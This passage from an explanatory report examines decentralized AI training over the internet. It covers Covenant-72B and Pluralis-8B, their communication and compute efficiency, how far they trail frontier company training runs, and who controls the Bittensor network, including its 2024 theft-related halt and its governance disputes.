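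Lidin and colleagues report that all communication, including the exchange of these updates through cloud storage, took an average of 70 seconds per round, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. For comparison, they cite INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model that Prime Intellect trained with DiLoCo. Every 38 minutes of computing was followed by 8.3 minutes of communication, so its chips were computing about 82 percent of the time.

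The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues assume, at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At those speeds, a 2-gigabyte upload would take about 145 seconds. With 20 contributors, each would then need another ten minutes to download about 38 gigabytes from the other 19, and the chips would be busy only a little over 60 percent of the time. Either the participants had much faster connections, or one of the other figures is wrong.

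The participants who trained Covenant-72B had unusual computers. Anyone who trains a full copy of a model needs enough memory for all the weights, a gradient for each weight, and two more numbers per weight that the training method keeps. At 32 bits each, these take about 1.2 terabytes for Covenant-72B, and error feedback adds another 291 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. Even with these, the software had to move some of the numbers in and out of the chips' memory between the computing and communicating parts of each round.

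### More copies make training less efficient

Participants who train separately learn partly different things, and averaging their models cancels some of what they learned. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training the same models on the same amount of text, both with DiLoCo and in the ordinary way. The table gives the difference in loss, where a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

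| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. With two copies, DiLoCo beat ordinary training at 4 and 10 billion weights. These results are encouraging for linking a few large data centers, but less so for combining thousands of small participants.

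Douillard and colleagues noticed that one reason for the penalty is that the learners' pseudo-gradients point in almost unrelated directions. The average of $M$ pseudo-gradients is therefore only about $1/\sqrt{M}$ as large as each of them, or a quarter as large with 16 learners. They corrected for this by averaging the sizes and the directions separately. Even so, their 2-billion-weight model scored 33.6 on tests with images when trained with 16 learners, compared with 36.8 with two. On text, the difference was only 0.6 points. Longer training may help too. With eight learners, the same model did slightly worse than an ordinarily trained one after 26 billion tokens (word pieces), but slightly better after 1.3 trillion.

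Covenant-72B was larger than any of these experiments. It combined up to 20 copies of a model six times the size of the largest one Google tested. Lidin and colleagues did not train a matching model in a data center for comparison, so the penalty at that scale is unknown.

Communication also takes longer as more people join a SparseLoCo run, because everyone downloads everyone else's update. With 100 contributors to Covenant-72B, each would need to download almost 200 gigabytes per round, which would take 52 minutes at 500 megabits per second. A network could reduce this by having some participants average the updates and send out only the result, but the others would then depend on them.

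Memory is a more basic limit. Training a full copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 the way Covenant-72B was trained would require about 39 times as much memory from each participant, which only someone with a data center could provide.

### Agora: split the model instead

Pluralis designed Agora so that people with a single graphics card could take part in training. In 2026 it used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights. Like IOTA on Bittensor, Agora divides the model into stages, each made up of consecutive layers. Pluralis-8B has 32 layers in seven stages, with six layers in each of the first and last stages and four in each of the five middle stages. Several computers hold copies of the same stage and share the work.

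Training uses two kinds of program, workers and trainers. A worker runs on a computer with a graphics card and holds one stage of the model. A trainer needs no graphics card and holds no part of the model. It sends a piece of text to a worker in the first stage and gets back intermediate results, called activations. It passes these to a worker in the second stage, and so on, until the last stage calculates how well the model predicted the text. The trainer then sends corrections back through the same workers in reverse order, and each worker uses them to calculate the gradient for its own layers.

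A trainer handles one piece of text at a time, and that text occupies only one stage at once, so Pluralis ran about 745 trainers simultaneously to keep the workers busy. A worker discards each piece of text as soon as it has sent its results, then repeats the calculation when the corrections come back. This takes extra computing, but it saves memory on the graphics card and makes workers easier to replace.

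### Compressing the signals between stages

Without compression, passing activations over the internet would take much longer than computing them. Pluralis-8B processes up to 4,096 tokens at a time and represents each one with 5,120 numbers. At 32 bits per number, a full input comes to 671 megabits, which takes 3.4 seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. A worker in a middle stage typically finished its calculation in less than 0.3 seconds.

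Agora shortens the message by restricting what the layers can produce. Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole model. Pluralis built the layers so that these outputs all lie in one small subspace, which has about 51 dimensions instead of 5,120. Similarly, it takes three numbers to locate a point in a room, but only two to locate a point on a sheet of paper in that room if everyone already knows where the sheet is.

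Let $U$ be a fixed matrix with 5,120 rows and about 51 columns that describes the subspace. Every matrix $W$ that a layer uses to write to the running total has the form

$$W = Z\,U^{\top}$$

and training changes only $Z$. If $X$ is the running total, a worker has to send only

$$(X - P - T)\,U$$

where $P$ and $T$ are parts that depend only on the tokens and their positions, so the receiver can work them out. The receiver multiplies the message by $U^{\top}$, adds $P$ and $T$ back, and recovers $X$ exactly. The message is now about 6.7 megabits and takes 0.03 seconds to send.

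Because of this compression, Pluralis-8B can't represent everything that an unrestricted model with the same dimensions could. It has 8.6 billion adjustable weights, whereas the unrestricted model would have about 12 billion.

### Keeping copies of a stage together

Workers in the same stage train on different text, so their copies of the stage's weights diverge. Averaging even one full layer would mean sending about 10 gigabits, which takes 50 seconds on a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Agora instead averages 5 percent of a stage's weights every 20 steps, choosing a different 5 percent each time, so it covers all of them in 400 steps, or about five and a half hours.

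The workers keep training while they exchange weights. This works because weights change slowly, so an average that is a few steps old is still useful. Gradients change a great deal from one step to the next. In Pluralis's 2025 run, Node0, workers exchanged compressed gradients at every step, and waiting for these exchanges became the main bottleneck.

By the time an average arrives, a worker's own weights have moved on. Agora therefore applies the average as a correction:

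$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + (\bar{\theta} - \theta_{\text{sent}})$$

If a worker sends a weight of 1.00 and has moved its own copy to 1.03 by the time it receives the group's average of 0.90, it adds the 0.03 change to the average and gets 0.93. This moves the worker toward the group while keeping the progress it has just made.

Because the copies differ, sending the corrections for a piece of text to a different worker from the one that processed it can hurt training. In a test with a 1-billion-weight model, Avraham and colleagues let trainers send corrections to any worker in the right stage. After 8,000 steps, the loss was about 0.4 higher than when trainers returned them to the worker that had processed the text.

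### Routing around failures

Trainers look up which workers are online about every 30 seconds. They give more text to faster workers and skip those that fail to respond. A newcomer can't help immediately because the copy of its stage it downloads is already out of date. For its first 400 steps, it only receives averages from the others. For the next 100, it processes text but has no influence on the average. At about 50 seconds per step, a newcomer takes around seven hours to become a full participant.

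Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days, from May 14 to June 23, 2026, on 500 billion tokens. After the first 5,000 steps, Pluralis opened the run to outsiders, who contributed 330 computers in total, with about 60 taking part at any one time. Computers joined 669 times and left 607 times.

Outside contributors worked only on the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, which together had about 30 percent of the run's computing power, and kept four of its own workers in every middle stage. Only Pluralis's computers calculated the averages, because a contributor who left during the calculation would have spoiled that part of the average for everyone. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights under Agora, but in this run Pluralis had workers in all seven stages and could have assembled the whole model.

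### What the internet cost

To measure efficiency, Avraham and colleagues divided tokens processed per second by the combined rated speed of all the graphics cards. Agora processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that the cards could in theory have performed. This is 63 percent of what a cluster of H100 chips achieves when training Llama 3.1 8B, a similar-sized model from Meta. At that efficiency, a network would need about 1.6 times the cluster's combined rated speed to train as fast. The comparison leaves out prices and the machines that ran the 745 trainers.

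Much of the loss came from cards sitting idle in the middle stages, where they were busy only 42 to 50 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent in the first stage and 81 percent in the last. Some of this idleness was deliberate, because Pluralis kept more workers in the middle stages than it needed so that departures wouldn't slow the run.

Faster connections would not have helped much, because above the required 200 megabits per second, contributors with more bandwidth did no more work than the others. Delay mattered more. Contributors with the shortest delays processed 98 batches of text per minute, compared with 58 for those with the longest. But the short-delay group also had many more L40S cards, a data-center model that did well in the run, so delay may account for only part of the difference.

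Pluralis also trained a comparison model on a dedicated cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, and its loss was slightly lower than Pluralis-8B's. Both models used the same restricted layers and sparse averaging, so the difference reflects only the effect of unreliable participants and connections. The compression's own effect on loss at this size remains unmeasured.

### Unequal hardware and dropouts

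Avraham and colleagues used a smaller model, with about 1 billion weights, to test how well Agora tolerates weak participants. They slowed some workers' connections until the fastest workers in a stage processed about ten times as much text as the slowest. The model learned about as well as it did with equal workers. They then added 36 workers with long delays, and some rounds of averaging took more than four and a half minutes. Seven of the 36 failed repeatedly and shut themselves down. Learning slowed during this phase and recovered afterward.

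In another experiment, Pluralis made workers fail during averaging. Learning slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85 percent of the expected participants completed a round, and it picked up again once the faulty workers were gone. A worker that stays but keeps failing can therefore do more harm than one that leaves, so Pluralis made each worker shut itself down if it failed two out of three rounds.

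Similarly, many contributors left the public run at once around step 40,000. The training loss was briefly disturbed but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. Slightly earlier, one middle stage had lost much of its computing power, which slowed the whole run because every piece of text has to pass through every stage. An attacker could therefore try to stop such a run by concentrating on one stage. These tests all involved ordinary failures, not participants trying to damage the model.

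### Who can take part, and in how large a run

The two runs asked very different things of their participants.

| | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the model held | All of it | One stage |
| Minimum hardware | Eight B200 chips | One graphics card with 24 GB of memory, plus 80 GB of ordinary memory |
| Connection | Up to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up (assumed) | At least 200 megabits per second down, with a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds |
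| Main data sent | About 2 GB every 30 steps | About 7 megabits per piece of text, plus about 1.5 gigabits every 20 steps |
| Outside participants | At most 20 contributors per round | About 60 at a time |

Some hobbyists could meet Pluralis-8B's requirements, although 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory is far more than most home computers have. But the model is much smaller than Covenant-72B, and nobody has yet shown that Agora works at the larger size.

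Avraham and colleagues expect communication to get easier as models grow. If $d$ is the number of values that represent each token, a layer's computing grows roughly with $d^2$, while the message between stages grows only with $d$. For a stage with $L$ layers and a compression rate of $c$,

$$\frac{\text{computing per stage}}{\text{data sent between stages}} \propto L\,d\,c$$

Doubling $d$ doubles the size of each message but quadruples the computation each worker does between messages, so the same amount of computation needs half as much bandwidth.

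The number of stages is a bigger problem. Each worker in the middle of Pluralis-8B held about 0.9 billion weights. If stages stayed that size, a model as large as Covenant-72B would need about 80 of them, and each piece of text would have to return to its trainer after every stage, in both directions. Pluralis could use more trainers to hide the delay, or make the stages larger, but larger stages need cards with more memory and take newcomers longer to download.

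Adding trainers and workers also strains the shared directory they use to find one another. The participants store this directory on their own computers, so a lookup may pass through several slow connections. When outsiders joined the Pluralis-8B run, lookups and updates initially took nine to ten times as long as before, and some took several seconds.

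## How capable the networks' models are

The best model that a permissionless network has pretrained, Covenant-72B, performs about as well on standard tests as a model Meta released in 2023. Training it took roughly a thousandth of the computing used in the largest known training run by a company. Users of these networks can still get much stronger models, because miners also run open-weight models that companies trained.

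### Four pretraining runs

For each word piece of training text, a model does about two operations per weight to make its prediction and four more to calculate the corrections. Training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ word pieces therefore takes about

$$C = 6ND$$

operations, or FLOP. The table applies this rule to the main runs.

| | Weights | Word pieces | Who could join | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
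| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants | 6.0 × 10²² |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with the hardware | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone whose computer passed the checks | 2.6 × 10²² |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 with at most 14 participants at a time, who together had 112 Nvidia H100 chips. Consilience came from Nous Research's Psyche network. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different participants over the whole run and reported batch sizes that imply about 5,500 rounds, which would take roughly 80 days without a break.

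Pluralis used a gatekeeper program that tested each computer's memory and connection and checked that nobody had altered its software. Pluralis also limited how many outside computers could take part at once and excluded the most powerful data-center chips to show that training could work without them. All the graphics cards in the run, including Pluralis's own, had a combined rated speed equal to that of about 40 H100s.

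Avraham and colleagues measured 3.1 × 10²² FLOP for Pluralis-8B, somewhat more than the rule gives. They judge the model by its training loss, which ended at 2.41, because they weren't trying to build a leading model. Adjustments to a model normally get smaller toward the end of training. Pluralis had scheduled this decline over about 1.3 trillion word pieces but ended the run at 500 billion, so the model probably fell short of what the same method could have achieved with a full schedule.

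### Covenant-72B and its rivals from 2023

Lidin and colleagues ran the same tests on Covenant-72B, the two earlier network models, and several models that companies and research groups trained in ordinary data centers. The most familiar test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Random guessing gives a score of 25.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | Llama 2 70B |
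|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B scored 1.5 points higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, with little more than half the training text and 57 percent of the computing. Llama 2 did better on five of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran. K2, an open model from the LLM360 project with a similar amount of training to Covenant-72B, did better than Covenant-72B on four. Lidin and colleagues take their results as a sign that open training over the internet can approach the quality of ordinary training.

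Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, since the models differ in their training text, their training recipes and how they split words. The text may matter most. Covenant-72B was trained mainly on DCLM, a filtered collection of web pages published in 2024, so Llama 2, which came out in 2023, couldn't have been trained on it. Covenant-72B's training finished with 14.2 billion word pieces of selected material, including instructions (27 percent), code (15 percent) and mathematics (13 percent). This stage made the model slightly worse at some simple tasks and better at harder ones.

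The selected material may also have taught Covenant-72B how to answer multiple-choice questions. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, yet it nearly matched INTELLECT-1 on questions about everyday physical tasks. A model can evidently learn a good deal from text and still do badly on that exam. Better data could therefore account for Covenant-72B's whole lead over Llama 2, and hide some loss of quality from training over the internet. Finding out would require training a matching model on the same text in a data center.

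They fine-tuned the chat version separately, after the network had finished. This version followed instructions better than the chat versions of Llama 2 70B and K2, and solved more competition mathematics problems (26 percent, compared with 11 and 19). On school arithmetic problems, it scored 64, behind K2's 79.

MMLU is of little use for comparing these models with current ones. Leading models were already scoring close to 90 in 2024, so the test no longer separates them. Its questions are also all multiple choice, with four options each, while people now give the strongest models software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Covenant-72B's score of 67 shows that it has the general knowledge of a good 2023 model, but is not evidence that it could complete such a project.

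The research institute Epoch AI offers a broader measure, an index that combines the results of many tests. In Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla estimates INTELLECT-1's score at about 98, similar to a coding model from the same period with only 1.5 billion weights. GPT-4, released more than a year and a half before INTELLECT-1, scored 122, according to Globaia, a website that charts the index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 at 150, and by mid-2026 Globaia showed the best model at 174. Covenant-72B would surely score higher than INTELLECT-1, but still far below the best model.

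### A thousandfold gap, or more

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is still xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is around 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B used and 19,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B used.

Newer models have probably used more training compute. Companies often reveal too little to calculate it directly, so Epoch AI sometimes has to infer it from a model's test scores, as its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* explains. The LessWrong essay *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts a 2026 frontier model, "probably Mythos 5", at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models in general grows fivefold each year. If that rate had held since Grok 4, the largest training run would now be near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

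| Company run | FLOP | Compared with Covenant-72B | Compared with Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 times | 19,000 times |
| 2026 model, forum estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 2,700 times | 50,000 times |
| December 2026, if the trend held | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10,000 times | 190,000 times |

The last row is only an extrapolation, and the forum estimate suggests that growth may have been slower. The first row is the safest comparison, but its network model is from 2026 and its company model is from 2025.

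The gap looks just as large in training time. Sevilla estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Atlanta could do about 3 × 10²⁰ useful training operations per second. At that speed, training Covenant-72B would take 27 minutes and training Pluralis-8B less than a minute and a half. In practice, no one could spread such small runs efficiently over so many chips. Still, Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site at the time could complete more than 20 such runs every month.

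Sevilla estimated that Templar's network, then training Covenant-72B, ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/300 of Fairwater's speed. That estimate seems much too high. In an average round, 16.9 participants together contributed training on about 200 million word pieces in just over 21 minutes. By the 6ND rule, that comes to 7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, or about 1/4,400 of Fairwater's speed.

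The networks also trail other projects that publish everything they do. In September 2026, the nonprofit Open Athena began training a model for Marin, an open research project, on computing donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each word piece. Training it on 18 trillion word pieces takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B took. Anyone can follow the run live and inspect its code and training logs. Marin therefore offers much of the openness that the networks' supporters want, on a larger scale and without a token, though it depended on one wealthy donor.

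### How fast the networks are catching up

Sevilla found that the largest internet training runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or roughly 20 times a year. Companies' runs grew five times a year. If both rates held, the networks would close the gap by a factor of four each year. For a gap of $G$, catching up would take

$$t = \frac{\ln G}{\ln(g_n / g_c)}$$

years, where $g_n$ and $g_c$ are the yearly growth factors for networks and companies. Sevilla's answer was five and a half years, which corresponds to a starting gap of about 2,000. The result depends heavily on how fast the networks grow:

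| Networks' growth per year | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 2,700 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 5.0 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 times | 10.0 years | 11.4 years |
| 5 times | Never | Never |

The most recent runs fit the bottom row better than the top one. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is growth of a little over five times a year, the same as the companies. Pluralis-8B used less than half as much as INTELLECT-1, though Pluralis chose to use small graphics cards. Two or three runs by different organizations don't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap has been closing since 2024. Much of the earlier growth came from a very low starting point, when a single serious project could multiply the record many times over.

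A run split among many participants would also produce a worse model than a data center using the same amount of computing. Sevilla calculates from Charles and colleagues' experiments that splitting a run among eight participants has the same effect as cutting its computing by a third. If efficiency keeps falling at this rate as participants are added, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a data center to reach the same quality. At the original growth rates, closing that sixfold gap would take another 1.3 years.

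Sevilla doesn't expect slow connections to stop the networks from growing. He is more doubtful that they can gather enough hardware, and he uses two earlier projects to estimate how much computing power they might reach. The volunteer project Folding@home peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's mining equipment was worth about $30 billion, which would pay for an AI data center able to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Sevilla concludes that the networks' training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their fast growth could last three to six years.

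Even the larger of these projects would fall short if companies' training runs kept growing at the same pace. By the end of 2030, the largest company run would use around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, a thousand times more than a network with Bitcoin's resources could manage. Companies may not sustain that growth until then, in which case the gap would be smaller. Sevilla thinks the networks are unlikely to catch up this decade, but he expects them to produce larger open models as chips and methods improve.

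### Bitcoin as a precedent

Long is more optimistic because he thinks payment can attract far more hardware than volunteering, which he accepts won't be enough. At its peak in March 2020, the volunteer network Folding@home had over two million devices, but by Long's figures their combined speed was less than 1 percent of that of the 350,000 H100 chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. Bitcoin pays its miners, and in 2022 they drew 17 gigawatts, about 70 times what Meta's chips would draw. Long compares electricity use because Bitcoin mining involves no floating-point arithmetic and so can't be measured in FLOP.

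The ratio has shrunk considerably since he made the comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Bitcoin's 2022 figure is about nine times OpenAI's 2025 figure. If OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the next two years, it alone would reach 17 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

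Measuring by electricity use also overstates how much equipment Bitcoin attracted. According to Sevilla's source, mining equipment and its buildings cost about $30 million for every 15 megawatts, or $2 per watt. Epoch AI's figures for Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, are $35 billion for 1.1 gigawatts, or about $32 per watt. The money invested in Bitcoin mining would therefore buy roughly one gigawatt of AI computing, not 17. That is still a large sum for a project with no company behind it, and far more than any AI network has attracted, but OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

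Bittensor creates about $248 million worth of new TAO a year. That equals half a percent of OpenAI's computing budget, and only some of the new TAO pays for training. TAO would have to become about 200 times as valuable for the new tokens to match OpenAI's budget.

Bitcoin also had an advantage in recruiting hardware. A modern mining machine can do almost nothing except mine, so its owner has few other ways to earn money from it. The owner of an AI chip can rent it to a company, so an AI network has to offer more than the company does.

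The networks have many chips to compete for. Sevilla counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's supply. Five large companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) hold about 71 percent of AI computing power, but that would leave everyone else with the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s, three times as many as in the largest known data center. Long points out that data centers could also join a network if it paid them enough.

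The two recent runs give mixed evidence about recruitment. Covenant-72B paid participants in tokens but attracted fewer than its developers had planned for, so the developers had to extend the training schedule to get through all the text. Pluralis attracted more participants than it accepted. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join its run, but only 208 got in, usually after hours of waiting, because the run was almost always full. Still, a few hundred interested people with graphics cards are far short of Folding@home's two million devices, and even further short of Bitcoin.

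If the networks found a cheap way to combine distant machines, companies could use it too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches how companies could spread a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen data centers thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch AI expects them to build larger single sites first.

### Starting from another developer's model

The gap in pretraining matters less if a network can start with a strong model that someone else has trained. In 2025, Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by improving QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well.

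This kind of training suits scattered machines because most of them only have to run the model. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines contributed attempts, while a separate group of computers updated the weights. Participants could keep working with a slightly outdated copy of the model while a new one was being sent. Prime Intellect discarded groups of attempts that had all done equally well, since the model could learn nothing from comparing them. Each update therefore required more attempts, and the scattered machines did four times as much computing as the ones that trained the model.

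Prime Intellect returned to centralized training for its next model, INTELLECT-3, so that model's results are not evidence of what a network of scattered machines can do. Sevilla describes the training as a larger run of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and thinks its success could lead to bigger runs of the same kind over the internet. Of the three INTELLECT models, only the first and weakest was pretrained over the internet.

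Networks that serve models without training them can offer the best open-weight models as soon as companies release them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the strongest open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. If a network with enough suitable hardware served a model like that, its users would be about half a year behind the frontier in cybersecurity, while Covenant-72B is roughly three years behind on general knowledge.

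Serving models also involves processing far more text than training them. If the Bittensor subnet Chutes processed as much text per dollar of revenue in August 2026 as it had in March, it handled around 2.8 trillion word pieces in August, two and a half times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on. Running a model takes about a third as much computing per word piece as training it, so the difference in computing is smaller. But someone who uses AI through Bittensor today is much more likely to be using a model from DeepSeek or Meta than one that Bittensor's miners trained, and the quality of that model depends mainly on what those companies release.

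## Who can halt or steer the networks in practice

In July 2024, the Opentensor Foundation halted every transaction on Bittensor about 35 minutes after a thief began emptying users' wallets. It could do this without a vote or help from miners because it controlled the computers that produce the chain's blocks. According to Bittensor, the Foundation still produces the blocks, and three of its keys can change the network's rules.

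### The July 2024 halt

According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), in May someone with leaked credentials uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI, the public site where programmers download Python packages. The fake version sent users' private keys to a web address that looked much like the Foundation's. On July 2, the thief used the keys to take about 32,000 TAO, then worth $8 million.

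The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the Foundation's account of that evening. The thefts began at 7:06 p.m. UTC, and the Foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26. At 7:41 it put the validators that produce the chain's blocks (not those that score miners) behind a firewall and the chain into "safe mode". Other computers could no longer connect to the chain, so nobody could move any tokens. Around 35 hours after the last transaction, the Foundation was still checking its code and planned to restart the chain gradually.

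Some of the network kept running during the halt. CryptoSlate quoted co-founder Ala Shaabana as saying that the chain was still producing blocks but permitting no transactions. A public website that tracks the chain had shown no new block for about ten hours, probably because the firewall had cut it off. The halt didn't switch off the miners' machines either, but validators report their scores as transactions, so the network probably couldn't update anyone's pay.

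Ten minutes earlier, at 7:31, Manifold, a company that builds on Bittensor, had worked with the operators of a bridge to shut it down. The bridge exchanges TAO for a version of it on the Ethereum blockchain. The thief had already moved 3,000 TAO over it, but the shutdown trapped another 10,000. Both interventions helped the victims, but the Foundation's also froze the tokens of everyone uninvolved in the theft, and nobody outside the Foundation could keep the chain open.

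### Who produces the blocks now

Bittensor's chain still accepts blocks only from approved computers. According to Bittensor, a program called Aura assigns these computers turns to produce blocks. Another, GRANDPA, makes a block irreversible once approved computers with more than two-thirds of the votes agree. Anyone with a third of the votes could therefore keep new blocks from becoming irreversible by refusing to vote, and the Foundation, as the block producer, can do this alone.

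Other people can run a computer that keeps a copy of the chain and checks each block. They would notice if the Foundation created a payment that broke the rules, but they can't add a transaction that the Foundation leaves out. So the Foundation could ignore one miner's registration or one validator's scores without disrupting anyone else.

The Foundation has been promising to give up this role for some time. The TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* described a plan to spread the chain's computers among several organizations within six months, partly to make the chain harder to shut down. The current roadmap still puts the change about a year away, and Bittensor's list of upgrades through October 2026 doesn't include it.

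### Three keys

Bittensor's *Governance* explains that software upgrades and other privileged operations require an administrator's permission called sudo. The holders of three Foundation keys, known as the triumvirate, control this permission. They can replace the chain's software and change the list of approved block producers.

Under the rules in the December 2024 edition of Bittensor's *Governance*, Foundation employees in the triumvirate proposed changes, and more than half of a Senate of leading validators had to approve them. Bittensor has since removed the Senate from its software and no longer holds votes on the chain.

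The remaining check is technical. RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, an upgrade notice from August 2026, required approval from both the triumvirate and an automated system that builds the software. Anyone could build the software from the published code and compare the result byte by byte with the official version. This makes it harder for a keyholder to hide code in an upgrade, but it doesn't let outsiders reject one.

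People who run copies of the Bittensor chain can't easily refuse an upgrade. New rules arrive through the chain itself, whereas Bitcoin users decide whether to install a new version. When Bittensor made a large upgrade in July, *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) told these operators that they could keep following the chain without installing anything.

Nearly everyone also depends on the same set of programs. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) reports that in April the Foundation handed nine code repositories, including Bittensor's main tools for users, to a new organization called Latent 11. Bittensor had no second team writing software for its network, whereas Ethereum has at least five independent teams. By July, Bittensor's developers had combined the chain, the tools and the website in one repository under the name RaoFoundation. Harmful code in shared tools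 can reach many users at once, as the fake package did in 2024.

Bittensor plans to bring back some outside control. In a February 2026 proposal, most of the accounts allowed to propose upgrades belonged to the Foundation, according to The TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a later version that would let up to 20 approved people make proposals. Two of the three triumvirate members would have to agree within seven days. Then up to 32 reviewers, half owners of leading subnets and half large holders of stake, would have one to two days to object. If they did nothing, the upgrade would take effect.

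Canceling an upgrade would take 51 percent of the reviewers, or 17 of 32. The 16 subnet owners therefore couldn't block one without help from a large stakeholder. The triumvirate could still reject any proposal.

In May, Steeves expected this system to arrive in the summer, according to The TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. It was still in development in August and isn't among the upgrades listed through October. Steeves also wants to dissolve the Foundation, but that alone wouldn't take the keys from the people who hold them.

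### Covenant AI's departure

On April 9, 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, where it ran three subnets: Templar, which had trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, which provided computing; and Grail, which worked on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its founder, Sam Dare, wrote that Bittensor had attracted people by promising that no single entity controlled it. "That promise is a lie," he wrote in a statement quoted in The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare said that Steeves controlled the triumvirate, made changes whenever he chose, and had punished Covenant for growing too big to manage.

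Steeves answered the specific accusations the next day, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported.

| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended new tokens for Covenant's subnets | He can't do that. He sold some of his alpha in the subnets because they weren't running |
| He took away Covenant's power to moderate its own channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, then restored the ability |
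| He declared Covenant's infrastructure obsolete | He wasn't sure what this meant |
| He used large token sales to apply pressure | He sold less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Under the payment rules at the time, selling alpha counted as withdrawing stake, which lowered a subnet's share of new TAO. A large investor could therefore reduce a subnet's income without any special permission. Steeves acknowledged that his sales had affected the payments in the same way as anyone else's. So he may be right that he couldn't suspend the payments, and Dare may also be right that one investor could seriously harm his subnets.

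Steeves also did not address the triumvirate in his denial, although it could change the payment rules through an upgrade, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled it. Unchained reported that a website called Tao Papers, which appeared on the day Covenant left, had published internal documents and an analysis of the chain's records. According to the site, 38 of the 41 upgrades between 2023 and 2026 came from infrastructure that Steeves controlled, and he signed first, with the other two keyholders following within minutes and without public discussion.

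Anyone can look up when an account signed an upgrade, but identifying who controlled the account takes other evidence. The other keyholders' quick signatures also don't prove that they would have approved anything, because they may have discussed the upgrades privately beforehand. Still, if the figures are right, one person started 93 percent of the changes to a network that was meant to have no one in charge.

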